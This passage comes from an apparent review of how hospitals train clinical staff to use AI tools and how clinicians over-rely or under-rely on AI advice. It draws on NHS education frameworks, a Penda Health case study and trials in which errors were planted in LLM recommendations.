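### General education, product training and practice

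Staff on Ward 6 would not have learned about the missing breathing rates from a general course on AI. Health Education England's *Foundational AI education for all healthcare workers* aims for awareness and familiarity rather than skill. It covers how algorithms learn from data, what regulators do, how developers test a product, and why people can trust an output too much or too little. Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024) think clinicians could acquire this foundation in a few hours, and say its purpose is to help them make sense of AI outside their own practice.

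Many staff have had no AI training. *Clinical nurses as digital guardians* cites a survey of 901 nurses in China in which only 14% had received any. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* reviews an Iranian hospital study in which 94% of nurses had received none. Knowing what AI is may not be the main gap, though. In *Preparing tomorrow's physicians for AI-driven healthcare*, Syeda, Alriyami and colleagues (2026) asked trainees in the United Arab Emirates to define AI, and 87% of the 154 who answered picked the right definition. Only 7% of those invited took part, so that figure may be too high for trainees as a whole.

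Product training covers the fact sheet, the screens and the local procedure. Health Education England lists the same four practical skills, word for word, under both foundational education and product training. One of them is weighing a prediction against other clinical information. These skills fit more naturally in product training, because a nurse needs an actual prediction to practise on.

Even after good product training, staff haven't yet used what they learned. Supervised practice lets them work through real cases in which the product failed, ideally from their own hospital and with the patients' names removed. The manager might show a nurse a patient's observations from 3 a.m., ask what she would do, then reveal the product's score and ask again. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review of AI for severe infection, recommends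 a similar approach, with a first assessment made without the AI and simulations that include deliberately wrong advice. The cases also need to include plenty of correct outputs, or the nurse will learn that disagreeing is always the safe answer.

Staff also need to know the medicine. In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, only 56% of 148 students had the subject knowledge needed to judge an LLM's answers. They were about eight weeks from their exams and might have done better later. Still, a student who doesn't know the right treatment can't spot a wrong one, however much she knows about LLMs. If somebody fails the practice cases, the supervisor has to find out whether she misunderstood the product or the condition.

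### Staff roles in the second NHS report

Different staff need different parts of this teaching. NHS AI Lab and Health Education England, in their second report (September 2022), grouped staff by what they do with AI, whatever their profession or seniority. One person can have several roles. The report illustrates these roles with a fictional product, tri-X, which prioritises chest X-rays for radiologists. In the example, one region helps design tri-X and another buys it.

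Health Education England's *Advanced AI education for specific workforce archetypes* sets out what each role should learn.

| Role | Work on tri-X | What they need to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shapers, who set national policy | Write the rules for approving tri-X, guidelines for using it and guidance on liability | How to use AI safely and ethically, and what is happening outside their own field |
| Drivers, who lead AI locally | Decide whether to buy it, and fund the team that monitors it | What to ask before buying, and how to judge the evidence |
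| Creators, who build AI | Develop and test it with the company | The clinical problem as well as the technology, and enough statistics to detect bias |
| Embedders, who install and monitor AI | Check its safety and test results, teach users and retrain them after updates | Regulation, evidence, algorithms, bias and workflow, all in detail |
| Users | Prioritise X-rays, override the product where appropriate, report errors and use the fall-back when it fails | How AI affects their own reasoning, and how to explain it to patients |

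The scheme is based on interviews and a literature review, so it proposes a way to organise education but does not show that such education works. The Embedder role is probably its most useful feature for a hospital, because it makes teaching somebody's job. The manager of Ward 6 already does this job, perhaps without the title or any time set aside for it.

Training starts with the people who buy the product. Health Education England's *What happens next* calls for training on a product and a plan for using it to be in place from procurement onwards. Once a hospital has signed the contract, it has less power to insist that the supplier explain how the product's score handles missing data or give notice of updates.

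Healthcare assistants who record breathing rates but never see the score aren't Users in any ordinary sense. They don't need a course on AI, but somebody should tell them why they mustn't leave the breathing rate box empty.

### What studies of training have measured

There is little good evidence that any of this teaching improves supervision. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) found 27 evaluations in a search up to August 2024, with about 2,160 learners in total. None randomly assigned people to receive training or go without it.

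Of the 27 courses, 44% lasted less than a week and 67% offered an introduction to AI. About half covered AI's limitations and risks, a third covered safe use in practice or critical appraisal, and only 7% had learners review existing AI tools. The studies therefore give very little evidence about the product training that a hospital has to provide.

The studies' measures are a bigger problem. Woods and colleagues sorted the results by a standard hierarchy for evaluating education. Nineteen studies reported what learners thought of the course, and 21 reported changes in attitudes or perceptions, including how capable learners felt. Six tested knowledge or skills. Two reported changes in behaviour at work, but these were changes such as starting a research project or a PhD, which have little to do with catching a wrong output. None measured benefits to patients or changes in how an organisation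 delivered care.

The courses varied widely. One was a 30-minute talk on AI and blockchain in breast cancer care, which left people no more willing to use AI. Another was a 12-week online course that 28 of 93 people completed. The study of a two-day online course in digital health had one of the better designs, comparing 33 participants with 29 people on a waiting list. Those who took the course improved on a test of understanding.

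Without a comparison group, a rise in scores is hard to interpret. People do better on a test the second time because they have seen it before. The least interested learners may also leave, which would raise the average even if no one learned anything. One radiology course began with 12 learners and had five at its last lecture. Where studies reported statistics, Woods and colleagues listed only the statistically significant results, so their summary probably looks more favourable than the full results would.

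More recent evaluations have some of the same weaknesses. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, 139 students rated their own AI literacy at 3.57 on average before the teaching and 4.23 afterwards, a large change, but only in self-rated literacy. *Factors influencing registered nurses' attitudes toward and literacy in artificial intelligence* cites a study in which the share of nurses with positive attitudes to AI rose from 16% to 83% after training. That result should make a hospital uneasy if it wants its nurses to notice errors, unless their ability rose too. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* goes further by assessing the clinical competence of general practitioners and internists, but it too is a before-and-after study of a course.

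Several newer trials do randomise doctors, but only after training all of them in AI. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* enrolled 60 AI-trained doctors to test the effect of the LLM. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* enrolled 72 AI-trained doctors to test a prompt designed to make them more careful. In a third trial, summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained planted errors. This is discouraging, but untrained doctors might have done even worse, and only a trial with an untrained group could show whether they would.

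A hospital could run a modest version itself. It can rarely train every ward in the same week, so it could train them in random order and use the wards still waiting as the comparison. Before the waiting wards were trained, staff on both sets of wards would work through the same cases, some with correct outputs and some with errors. Randomising wards is better than randomising individuals, because a nurse who has just learned about missing breathing rates will, and should, tell her colleagues. With four wards, though, an excellent ward sister or a bad month could explain the whole difference, so several hospitals using the same product would have to take part.

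Surveys of working nurses can at least suggest what to test. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* found that nurses in one Romanian hospital who knew more about the rules on AI were more likely to use the warning system as the procedure required. Nurses who had attended training were also more likely to use it correctly, but this link weakened once the analysis adjusted for knowledge. Attendance may matter much less than knowledge, or training may work by increasing knowledge, in which case the adjustment hides its benefit. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, or rule out that careful nurses both learn the rules and follow them.

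### Penda Health

Penda Health, a private company that runs outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, kept training its staff while they learned to use an LLM adviser called AI Consult. The adviser was a button in the electronic patient record. A clinician pressed it and chose one of several types of request. The software then sent the details of the visit, without the patient's identity, to GPT-4, which returned advice on diagnosis, tests or treatment. Most of the users were clinical officers, who have a degree and treat patients but are not doctors.

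*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) combined computer logs from all 16 clinics with interviews, observation and group discussion involving 42 staff. Clinicians used the adviser in 56,050 of 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024, and the share of visits in which they used it rose from 4% to 47%.

Seven of the staff recalled being afraid at first that the software might replace them or sceptical that it would add anything. One clinician described more than three training sessions before the launch, first with physicians and then with the computer team. Obong'o and colleagues attribute the staff's growing confidence to continued training, support from colleagues and improvements to the product.

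Clinicians complained that the early answers were too long for a busy clinic, so Penda added a version of no more than a paragraph. The short version accounted for 61% of all requests, compared with 15% for the long version. Some staff still used the long version for difficult cases or for learning.

The interviews suggest that staff had learned some of the adviser's limits. They said it recommended drugs unavailable in Kenya and tests their clinics didn't usually do, and that its advice on fluids for dehydration could differ from the national protocol. Four said it misidentified medicines, for example by mistaking a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Failures like these belong on a fact sheet, and staff who use the product every day are well placed to report them.

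The study can't show that repeated training made clinicians confident and that this confidence led them to use the adviser, because every clinic received the training and nobody compared staff who had attended more sessions with those who had attended fewer. Use might instead have grown through habit, encouragement from managers or word of mouth. The product improvements are an especially doubtful explanation, because the short version was already available when the count began. The only software change during those eight months was a request for feedback on the clinician's notes, which was added in September and which hardly anyone used.

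The evidence on confidence comes from interviews in which clinicians recalled how their feelings had changed. Obong'o and colleagues did not measure confidence at both the start and the end. Outside researchers chose the interviewees at random within eight selected clinics, which is a strength, but staff may still speak generously about a tool their employer built.

Heavier use also doesn't mean better supervision. A clinician who accepted every answer and one who checked each carefully would look the same in the logs. Clinicians rated 31% of the answers, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. Since the same workforce described wrong drugs and unsuitable tests, a thumbs-up can't be a reliable sign that somebody checked the answer and found it correct. The study didn't measure competence or patient outcomes.

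Clinicians also decided when to ask for advice, and tended to skip it when a case looked familiar. This saves time when they are right, but when they are confident and wrong, they don't ask for the advice, so training them to judge it won't help. Obong'o and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest designs that don't depend on the clinician asking.

### How training goes wrong

Penda held several sessions, whereas 30% of the courses that Woods and colleagues reviewed were a single event. A single session at launch comes at a bad time for learning about failures, because none of the staff has seen one yet, and it goes out of date at the first update. In *Artificial intelligence literacy, anxiety, and attitudes among registered nurses*, nurses who attended AI training four or five times a year had the highest literacy and those who attended three times or fewer had the lowest, though this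 may be because keen nurses attend more often. Even a 20-minute second session about a month after launch would let staff discuss outputs that had puzzled them.

Health Education England's interviewees said in 2022 that most users relied on suppliers for training and that no standards governed that training. Small companies may lack the staff to teach a large workforce across many sites. A supplier's trainer knows the product better than anyone in the hospital, but has a reason to emphasise its strengths and can't know how the ward usually works. Health Education England's *Overview of suggested approach* therefore recommends teaching materials that don't come from suppliers.

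It is better for the supplier and the hospital to share the teaching. In a case study from the AI and Digital Regulations Service, three sites introduced the same AI software, and the project team developed the training in stages, partly to answer questions that arose from each site's workflow. At Ward 6, the supplier could explain the screens and answer technical questions, and a senior nurse could teach the section on failures. The hospital should also ask the supplier whether the device is safe only with trained users, because if so, recommended training can become a legal requirement under UK law.

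Lack of time is another barrier. Woods and colleagues found it reported in seven of their 27 studies, either because of scheduling or because learners couldn't finish the work. Health Education England asks for study leave, funding and protected time for clinicians still in training, and its second report with the NHS AI Lab also calls for protected time to learn digital skills. A nurse who has to do an online module between drug rounds will click through it. If the hospital can't spare staff for an hour, it should cut the content to what they most need and pay for cover while they learn it, so that they don't have to do it at home in their own time.

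Night staff can have their own session, as on Ward 6, but the hospital can't hold a course for every agency nurse who comes for a single night shift. It can give her the fact sheet at handover, tell her which colleague on duty knows the product, and have her answer five questions before her login works. If she fails them, somebody else should act on the scores that night. This will sometimes be awkward, and if it happens every night, the ward has too few trained staff to use the product safely.

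The hardest training failure to notice is when staff gain confidence faster than ability, because everyone involved is pleased with the course. Using a product can have the same effect without any training. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the correct diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 40% of the time when it was wrong. They were somewhat more confident with the AI switched on, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.058), and their confidence didn't depend on whether the AI was right.

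A feedback form can't show whether training has made staff more confident without making them better at catching errors. The AI and Digital Regulations Service suggests evaluating users' knowledge and confidence with surveys and written feedback, which is a reasonable start but leaves out performance. The manager of Ward 6 should also give staff a dozen practice cases before the training and a dozen different ones after it, and ask how sure they are of each answer. If their confidence goes from six to eight and they still miss half of the planted errors, the course has made the ward less safe, and she should postpone the launch again.

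## Helping clinicians to accept right outputs and reject wrong ones

The practice cases on Ward 6 can reveal when nurses accept a wrong score or dismiss a right one. Advice that prevents one of these mistakes often causes the other. If the manager simply urges scepticism, staff may catch more wrong scores but also ignore more patients who need help.

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people aren't always effective or consistent reviewers, yet many hospitals assume that a person who reviews outputs will accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. A hospital needs a way to measure how well its own staff do this.

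### Counting both kinds of mistake

We can measure over-reliance by the share of wrong outputs a clinician accepts, and under-reliance by the share of right outputs they reject.

Suppose a product reads 200 scans and gets 20 wrong. Assume that a doctor who rejects a wrong output then reaches the right answer, and that a doctor who rejects a right output reaches a wrong answer. Four doctors might respond to the outputs as follows.

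| Doctor | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Agreement with the product | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams accepts everything | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 180 (0%) | 100% | 180 (90%) |
| Brown rejects freely | 5 of 20 (25%) | 27 of 180 (15%) | 79% | 168 (84%) |
| Clark rejects selectively | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6 of 180 (3%) | 91% | 186 (93%) |
| Davis rejects at random | 18 of 20 (90%) | 16 of 180 (9%) | 91% | 166 (83%) |

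Brown catches the most errors, 15, but finishes six points behind Adams, who never checks anything. Under these assumptions, checking helps only if a doctor rejects more wrong outputs than right ones. Clark and Davis agree with the product equally often but finish ten points apart, so a hospital that tracked only agreement would miss the difference between them. A hospital that counted only errors caught would rate Brown the best.

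Brown may still be the safest of the four, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong output is more than seven times as harmful as rejecting a right one, Brown does less harm than Clark. That could be true in cancer screening, where a miss may delay treatment and a needless rejection may only mean another scan. The hospital should decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake before it sees anyone's results.

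The example also overstates how well sceptical doctors would do in practice, because a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

### Agreement without influence

A clinician can match a wrong output without relying on it, by making the same mistake. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) showed how much this matters. Thirteen Spanish family doctors each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses throughout, but in nearly half the consultations the doctor couldn't see the suggestions.

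When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 57% of consultations where doctors could see the suggestions and 40% where they couldn't. So about 70% of the matches that looked like over-reliance would probably have happened without the suggestions. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09). One of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

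A better test records the clinician's own answer, then the output, then the final answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures that use all three:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to a right output ÷ all wrong first answers met by a right output

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite a wrong output ÷ all right first answers met by a wrong output

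Both rates should be close to 100%. They leave out cases where the clinician and the product agreed from the start, so they measure how well the clinician handles disagreement. But this means few cases count. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, the product is right 90% of the time and the two make unrelated errors, 200 cases would include about 36 where the doctor should switch to the product's answer and 16 where the doctor should keep their own. A dozen practice cases would include only about one where the doctor should not switch, unless the trainer planted more errors than the product normally makes.

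### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

For a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge an LLM's answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

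Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored each answer on the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

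These averages may understate the effect of reading a wrong recommendation. Three of the six cases had no planted errors in either group, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It compared good AI advice with advice that was wrong half the time, and almost anyone would do better with the good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that did include a baseline without AI. Diagnostic accuracy fell below that baseline when the AI advice was wrong and improved greatly when it was right.

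The trial also cannot show whether the lower scores reflect a bias towards automation or only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A false laboratory result or a wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague would presumably lower doctors' scores too. To distinguish these explanations, a trial would need another group who read the same wrong advice but believed it came from a person.

Whether wrong advice comes from AI or a colleague matters more for theory than for practice, because a misdiagnosed patient is no better off if a colleague could have caused the same mistake. If doctors are misled equally by both, telling them to be wary of AI in particular is unlikely to help much, and they need better ways to check any advice.

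### A trial of warnings

The same researchers then tested a remedy and posted the results in June 2026 as a preprint, which is not yet peer-reviewed. Seventy-two doctors, all with training in LLMs, worked through six vignettes with advice from a newer version of ChatGPT. Half of the doctors saw only the advice, and the other half also saw two warnings. For both halves, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the vignettes.

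*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors who saw two warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. One warning stated ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and was the same in every case. The other showed a percentage and a traffic light for the particular case, based on the average of ratings of the advice by three LLMs from different families.

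This evidence is better than the evidence for most remedies, because the researchers randomised doctors and used planted errors. But the doctors saw both warnings together, so nobody can say which one helped. The main result is also a single reasoning score, which would rise if doctors rejected more wrong advice, if a green light made them readier to accept right advice, or both, and a hospital would want to know which. In late March the trial's registry entry still gave a target of 50 doctors, but the researchers recruited 22 more. It would help to know why, and whether they had looked at any results first.

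The traffic light can only work if the checking models detect the error. Suppose each of three models misses one error in five. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss fewer than one error in a hundred. If they always miss the same errors, all three will miss one in five, and the second and third models add nothing. The real rate is probably in between, because LLMs from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may repeat the same outdated guideline.

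A shared error would then reach the doctor marked green. In the example of the 20 wrong outputs, suppose that a doctor without any warnings catches 10. With the traffic light, she catches 14 of the 15 errors marked red but only one of the five marked green, because she takes green to mean that she needn't look closely. She now catches 15 errors instead of 10, but patients whose conditions lead to the errors marked green are worse off than before.

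Researchers who plant errors by hand may not reproduce this problem, because a deliberate, clinically significant error may be easier for another LLM to spot than one LLMs make on their own. Before buying such a warning, a hospital should ask how often it showed green for errors the product made in real use.

### Older experiments with images and advice

Most of the well-known experiments from before 2025 used tools that read images or gave simple diagnostic advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system.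 Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are alarming, but they don't predict what would happen in a breast clinic. Suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, and, as in the first Pakistani trial, the study compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice.

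Warning clinicians that a system is unreliable, or explaining its reasoning, may not be enough to protect them from its errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which a systematically biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and explanations of the model's reasoning didn't fully undo the harm.

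Imaging studies also found that AI helps some readers much more than others. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a Taiwanese study in which the most junior readers improved most. But in the paper's own study of collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists gained 42.6 points on subtle cases, so experienced doctors may also benefit greatly when a case is hard enough.

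### Explanations and citations since 2025

Later experiments tested explanations written by LLMs, and the results depended heavily on the format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 cases.

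Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right more often than those who worked alone, by 12.2 percentage points. The gains from seeing a single diagnosis (5.0 points) or a list of diagnoses (2.5 points) could be due to chance. The table shows how often radiologists' answers matched GPT-4's. For the list, only its top diagnosis counts as GPT-4's answer.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
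|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 90% | 81% | 25% | 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 88% | 75% | 63% | 80% |
| Step by step | 80% | 91% | 94% | No such cases | 30% |

The list of five diagnoses did badly. Radiologists usually accepted its top diagnosis even when it was wrong, perhaps because five options look like a complete set. This is surprising, since doctors learn to write such lists to avoid settling on an answer too soon.

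Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors. Their figures support this when the comparison is with the list, but not with the bare diagnosis, where radiologists accepted wrong answers about equally often (30% against 31%). They also accepted 94% of right diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation, so flawed reasoning seldom deterred them. Some of the step-by-step format's advantage may have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it had to reason in steps. An analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the format. Another analysis, which used only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, found no significant advantage, but it left out the cases where the format could have made the most difference. GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format, so one unusual case could change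 the acceptance rates for wrong answers a lot.

Citations seem easier to check than reasoning because the doctor can read the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 doctors who work in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions. After answering each one alone, they saw an LLM's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and could then change their own.

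Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the LLM's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. They were far from accepting the LLM's answers blindly, though still well short of ideal. They switched to its answer 64.3% of the time when they had started wrong and it was right, and kept their own 64.6% of the time when they had started right and it was wrong.

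The results looked very different once Chanda and colleagues separated the cases by how the doctors had rated the citations.

| | At least one citation seemed to support the LLM's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, LLM right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, LLM wrong: doctor stood firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the citations didn't appear to support the LLM's answer, the doctors were excellent at rejecting wrong answers, but they also rejected two-thirds of the right answers that would have corrected their mistakes. When the citations did appear to support it, they accepted most of the right answers, but also gave up most of their own right answers when the LLM was wrong. They often failed to notice when a passage discussed the right disease and drug without showing that the answer was correct. They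 missed this even though the study made them judge every citation, which a busy doctor might skip.

The row on standing firm covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't vary the quality of the citations, so the support may not have caused the doctors to change their minds. A doctor who was already unsure might have been more inclined to see support in a vague passage. Still, this is the pattern to expect from a traffic light that sometimes shows green for a wrong answer.

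*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites a useful rule that an explanation reduces over-reliance only when it makes checking the output easier than accepting it blindly. Five pages of guideline text fail that test, but a link to the patient's potassium result, next to a claim that the potassium is high, would pass it.

### Who relies too much, and when

Junior staff did worst with wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. They also have the most to gain from right outputs. Experts may be more prone to rejecting right outputs. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists seemed reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Training both groups to be more sceptical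 might therefore help trainees but worsen consultants' decisions.

Cusacovich and colleagues found a similar split by skill. The AI assistant raised accuracy by 34.8 points among the doctors who had done worst without it, and made no clear difference among those who had done best. It also helped a great deal with the hardest cases and seemed to lower accuracy slightly on the easiest. These contrasts are probably too large, because the researchers used the same unassisted results to rank the doctors and to measure their improvement. A doctor who was unlucky in her ten or so unassisted cases would look weak, then appear to improve with AI when her luck returned to normal.

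Experience can also affect the AI's output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with AI-assisted ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, and using it did not improve the operators' decisions about biopsies. Operators who scan badly may need to trust the AI less than their more skilled colleagues do, but they probably don't know that.

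Clinicians' self-rated confidence is a poor guide to whether they are accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. In the autism study described earlier, their confidence didn't depend on whether the AI was right. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, at least 96% of the doctors agreed that seeing the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. Yet among the doctors who answered before consulting the AI, its advice lowered the score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases.

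Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, suggest why this might happen. Doctors often sense that something isn't right, and respond by slowing down or asking a colleague. A fluent answer from an LLM may remove that feeling without solving the problem. An LLM also seldom challenges the doctor's reasoning, as a colleague might. Hunton and colleagues add that clinicians tend to consult AI on problems at the edge of their knowledge, where they are least able to judge the reply. This is an argument rather than an experiment, but it fits the finding from Penda Health that clinicians skipped the adviser when a case looked familiar.

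Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images. They measured a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning that experts abandoned an initially correct estimate because of wrong AI advice. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the experts follow wrong advice more closely, so their estimates were further off. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that time pressure generally made pathologists less confident in their decisions and more reliant on the AI.

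But the AI may also be most useful when clinicians are in a hurry. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports that pathologists' performance dropped noticeably under time pressure when they worked alone, and dropped less when they used AI. A rushed clinician with a good product may do better on average than a rushed clinician without one, but also be more exposed to the product's mistakes.

There is much less evidence on fatigue. Hunton and colleagues argue that lack of sleep, high workload and burnout may make it harder to recognise AI errors, as they do with other errors of reasoning. In a study by Cusacovich and colleagues, the AI seemed to help doctors less when they had completed more consultations in the previous two hours, but this could be chance (p = 0.08). Those doctors were also at home with a headset rather than on a ward. The manager of Ward 6 would have to give nurses practice cases at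 five in the morning to find out how they respond to a wrong score at that hour.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two kinds. Some, such as asking clinicians to commit to their own answer first, make people consider the evidence for themselves. Others, such as explanations and displayed uncertainty, help people understand the system and how reliable it is. A hospital can also add a second reader, either a colleague or another AI system.

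| Remedy | Best available evidence | Main weakness | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgment first | Everett and colleagues: 82% with own judgment first, 85% with AI first | No planted errors | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per case |
| Displayed uncertainty | The Pakistani trial of warnings: 7.6 points higher | May show green for an error that the checking models share | Probably seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation | Spitzer and colleagues: 12.2 points higher than working alone | Wrong diagnoses accepted as often as with a bare answer | About 40 seconds of reading |
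| Citations | Chanda and colleagues: accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% | Weak citations can make a wrong answer look well supported | Reading up to five passages |
| Second human reader | None of the trials above tested one | Effect unknown | A colleague's time for each case reviewed |

Clinicians may be asked to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer because, once they have seen it, they may find it hard to think of another. Everett and colleagues randomised 70 US doctors to see GPT-4's analysis either before or after giving their own. In both groups, the AI then compared the two analyses and criticised each diagnosis. Doctors who judged first did no better overall, and they scored 8.9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps. However, the researchers planted no errors and GPT-4 did well on these cases, so relying on it carried little risk. Judging first might be better with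 a less accurate AI, so this trial does not show that seeing the AI's answer first is safe.

The trial revealed a flaw in how the AI gave a second opinion. In a sample of cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen them, and 3% of the time when it answered first. It seems to have echoed the doctor, which makes its agreement much weaker evidence that the doctor is right. The software should complete its own analysis before it receives the doctor's, and keep the result hidden until the doctor has answered. This fix is simple and takes no extra time for the doctor.

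Judging first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when doctors saw the AI's output first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds, or about half an hour over 20 cases. Judging first could be much quicker on a ward, where a nurse could tap "worried" or "not worried" before the deterioration score appears. But it can't work for an alarm, which is what brings the nurse to the bed, or for a pump that has already started.

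Of the remedies here, displaying uncertainty takes the least effort from the clinician, and it is the only one tested in a randomised trial with planted errors. It is better suited to a particular case than to the product as a whole. A notice that "this tool can make mistakes" applies to every output, so it can't help anyone choose between them. For the deterioration score, the most useful warning would be that nobody has entered a breathing rate since the morning.

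Explanations take more time than they appear to. Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step answers averaged 189 words and their single diagnoses 63, a difference of about 40 seconds of reading at 200 words a minute. In the consultations that Cusacovich and colleagues studied, suggestions with brief reasons and prompts for further questions lengthened the visit by 10.7%, or 35 seconds. These delays add to the work of checking, and a clinician who is running late may stop reading the explanations.

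A second human reader is the most expensive remedy, so hospitals may want to use one only when a clinician rejects an output. This would help with under-reliance but not over-reliance. In the example of 200 scans, Brown's 42 rejections would go to a colleague, and if that colleague were always right, Brown's accuracy would rise from 84% to 97.5%. Clark's would rise from 93% to 96%. The errors Brown and Clark had accepted would never reach the second reader, and Adams, who accepts everything, would get no help.

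If clinicians record their own answer first, the hospital can instead send a colleague every case in which that answer differed from the AI's, even if the clinician then accepted the AI's answer. This would catch cases in which the doctor was right at first but switched to the LLM's wrong answer. It would not catch cases in which both made the same error from the start. It would also take a lot of work. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the doctor and the LLM disagreed, with one of them right, in 219 of 736 decisions (about 30%), and a colleague would have had to review at least those. A hospital that can't review so many cases could limit the second reading to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a patient home or starting a dangerous drug.

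## Wellbeing when AI drafts notes and summaries

A doctor who uses an ambient scribe reviews a draft note instead of writing one. Doctors who volunteer to use one usually report less exhaustion afterwards, and randomised trials suggest that at least some of the relief is real. Researchers know much less about how carefully doctors read the drafts.

### From writing to reviewing

Writing a note takes time, but it makes the doctor go back over the visit and decide what was important. A doctor reviewing an AI draft can sign it without doing either. The draft may leave out something important, such as chest pain the patient mentioned on the way to the door, or describe a normal heart examination that never took place. It may also attribute a fact to the wrong person, such as by recording a mother's breast cancer as the patient's own.

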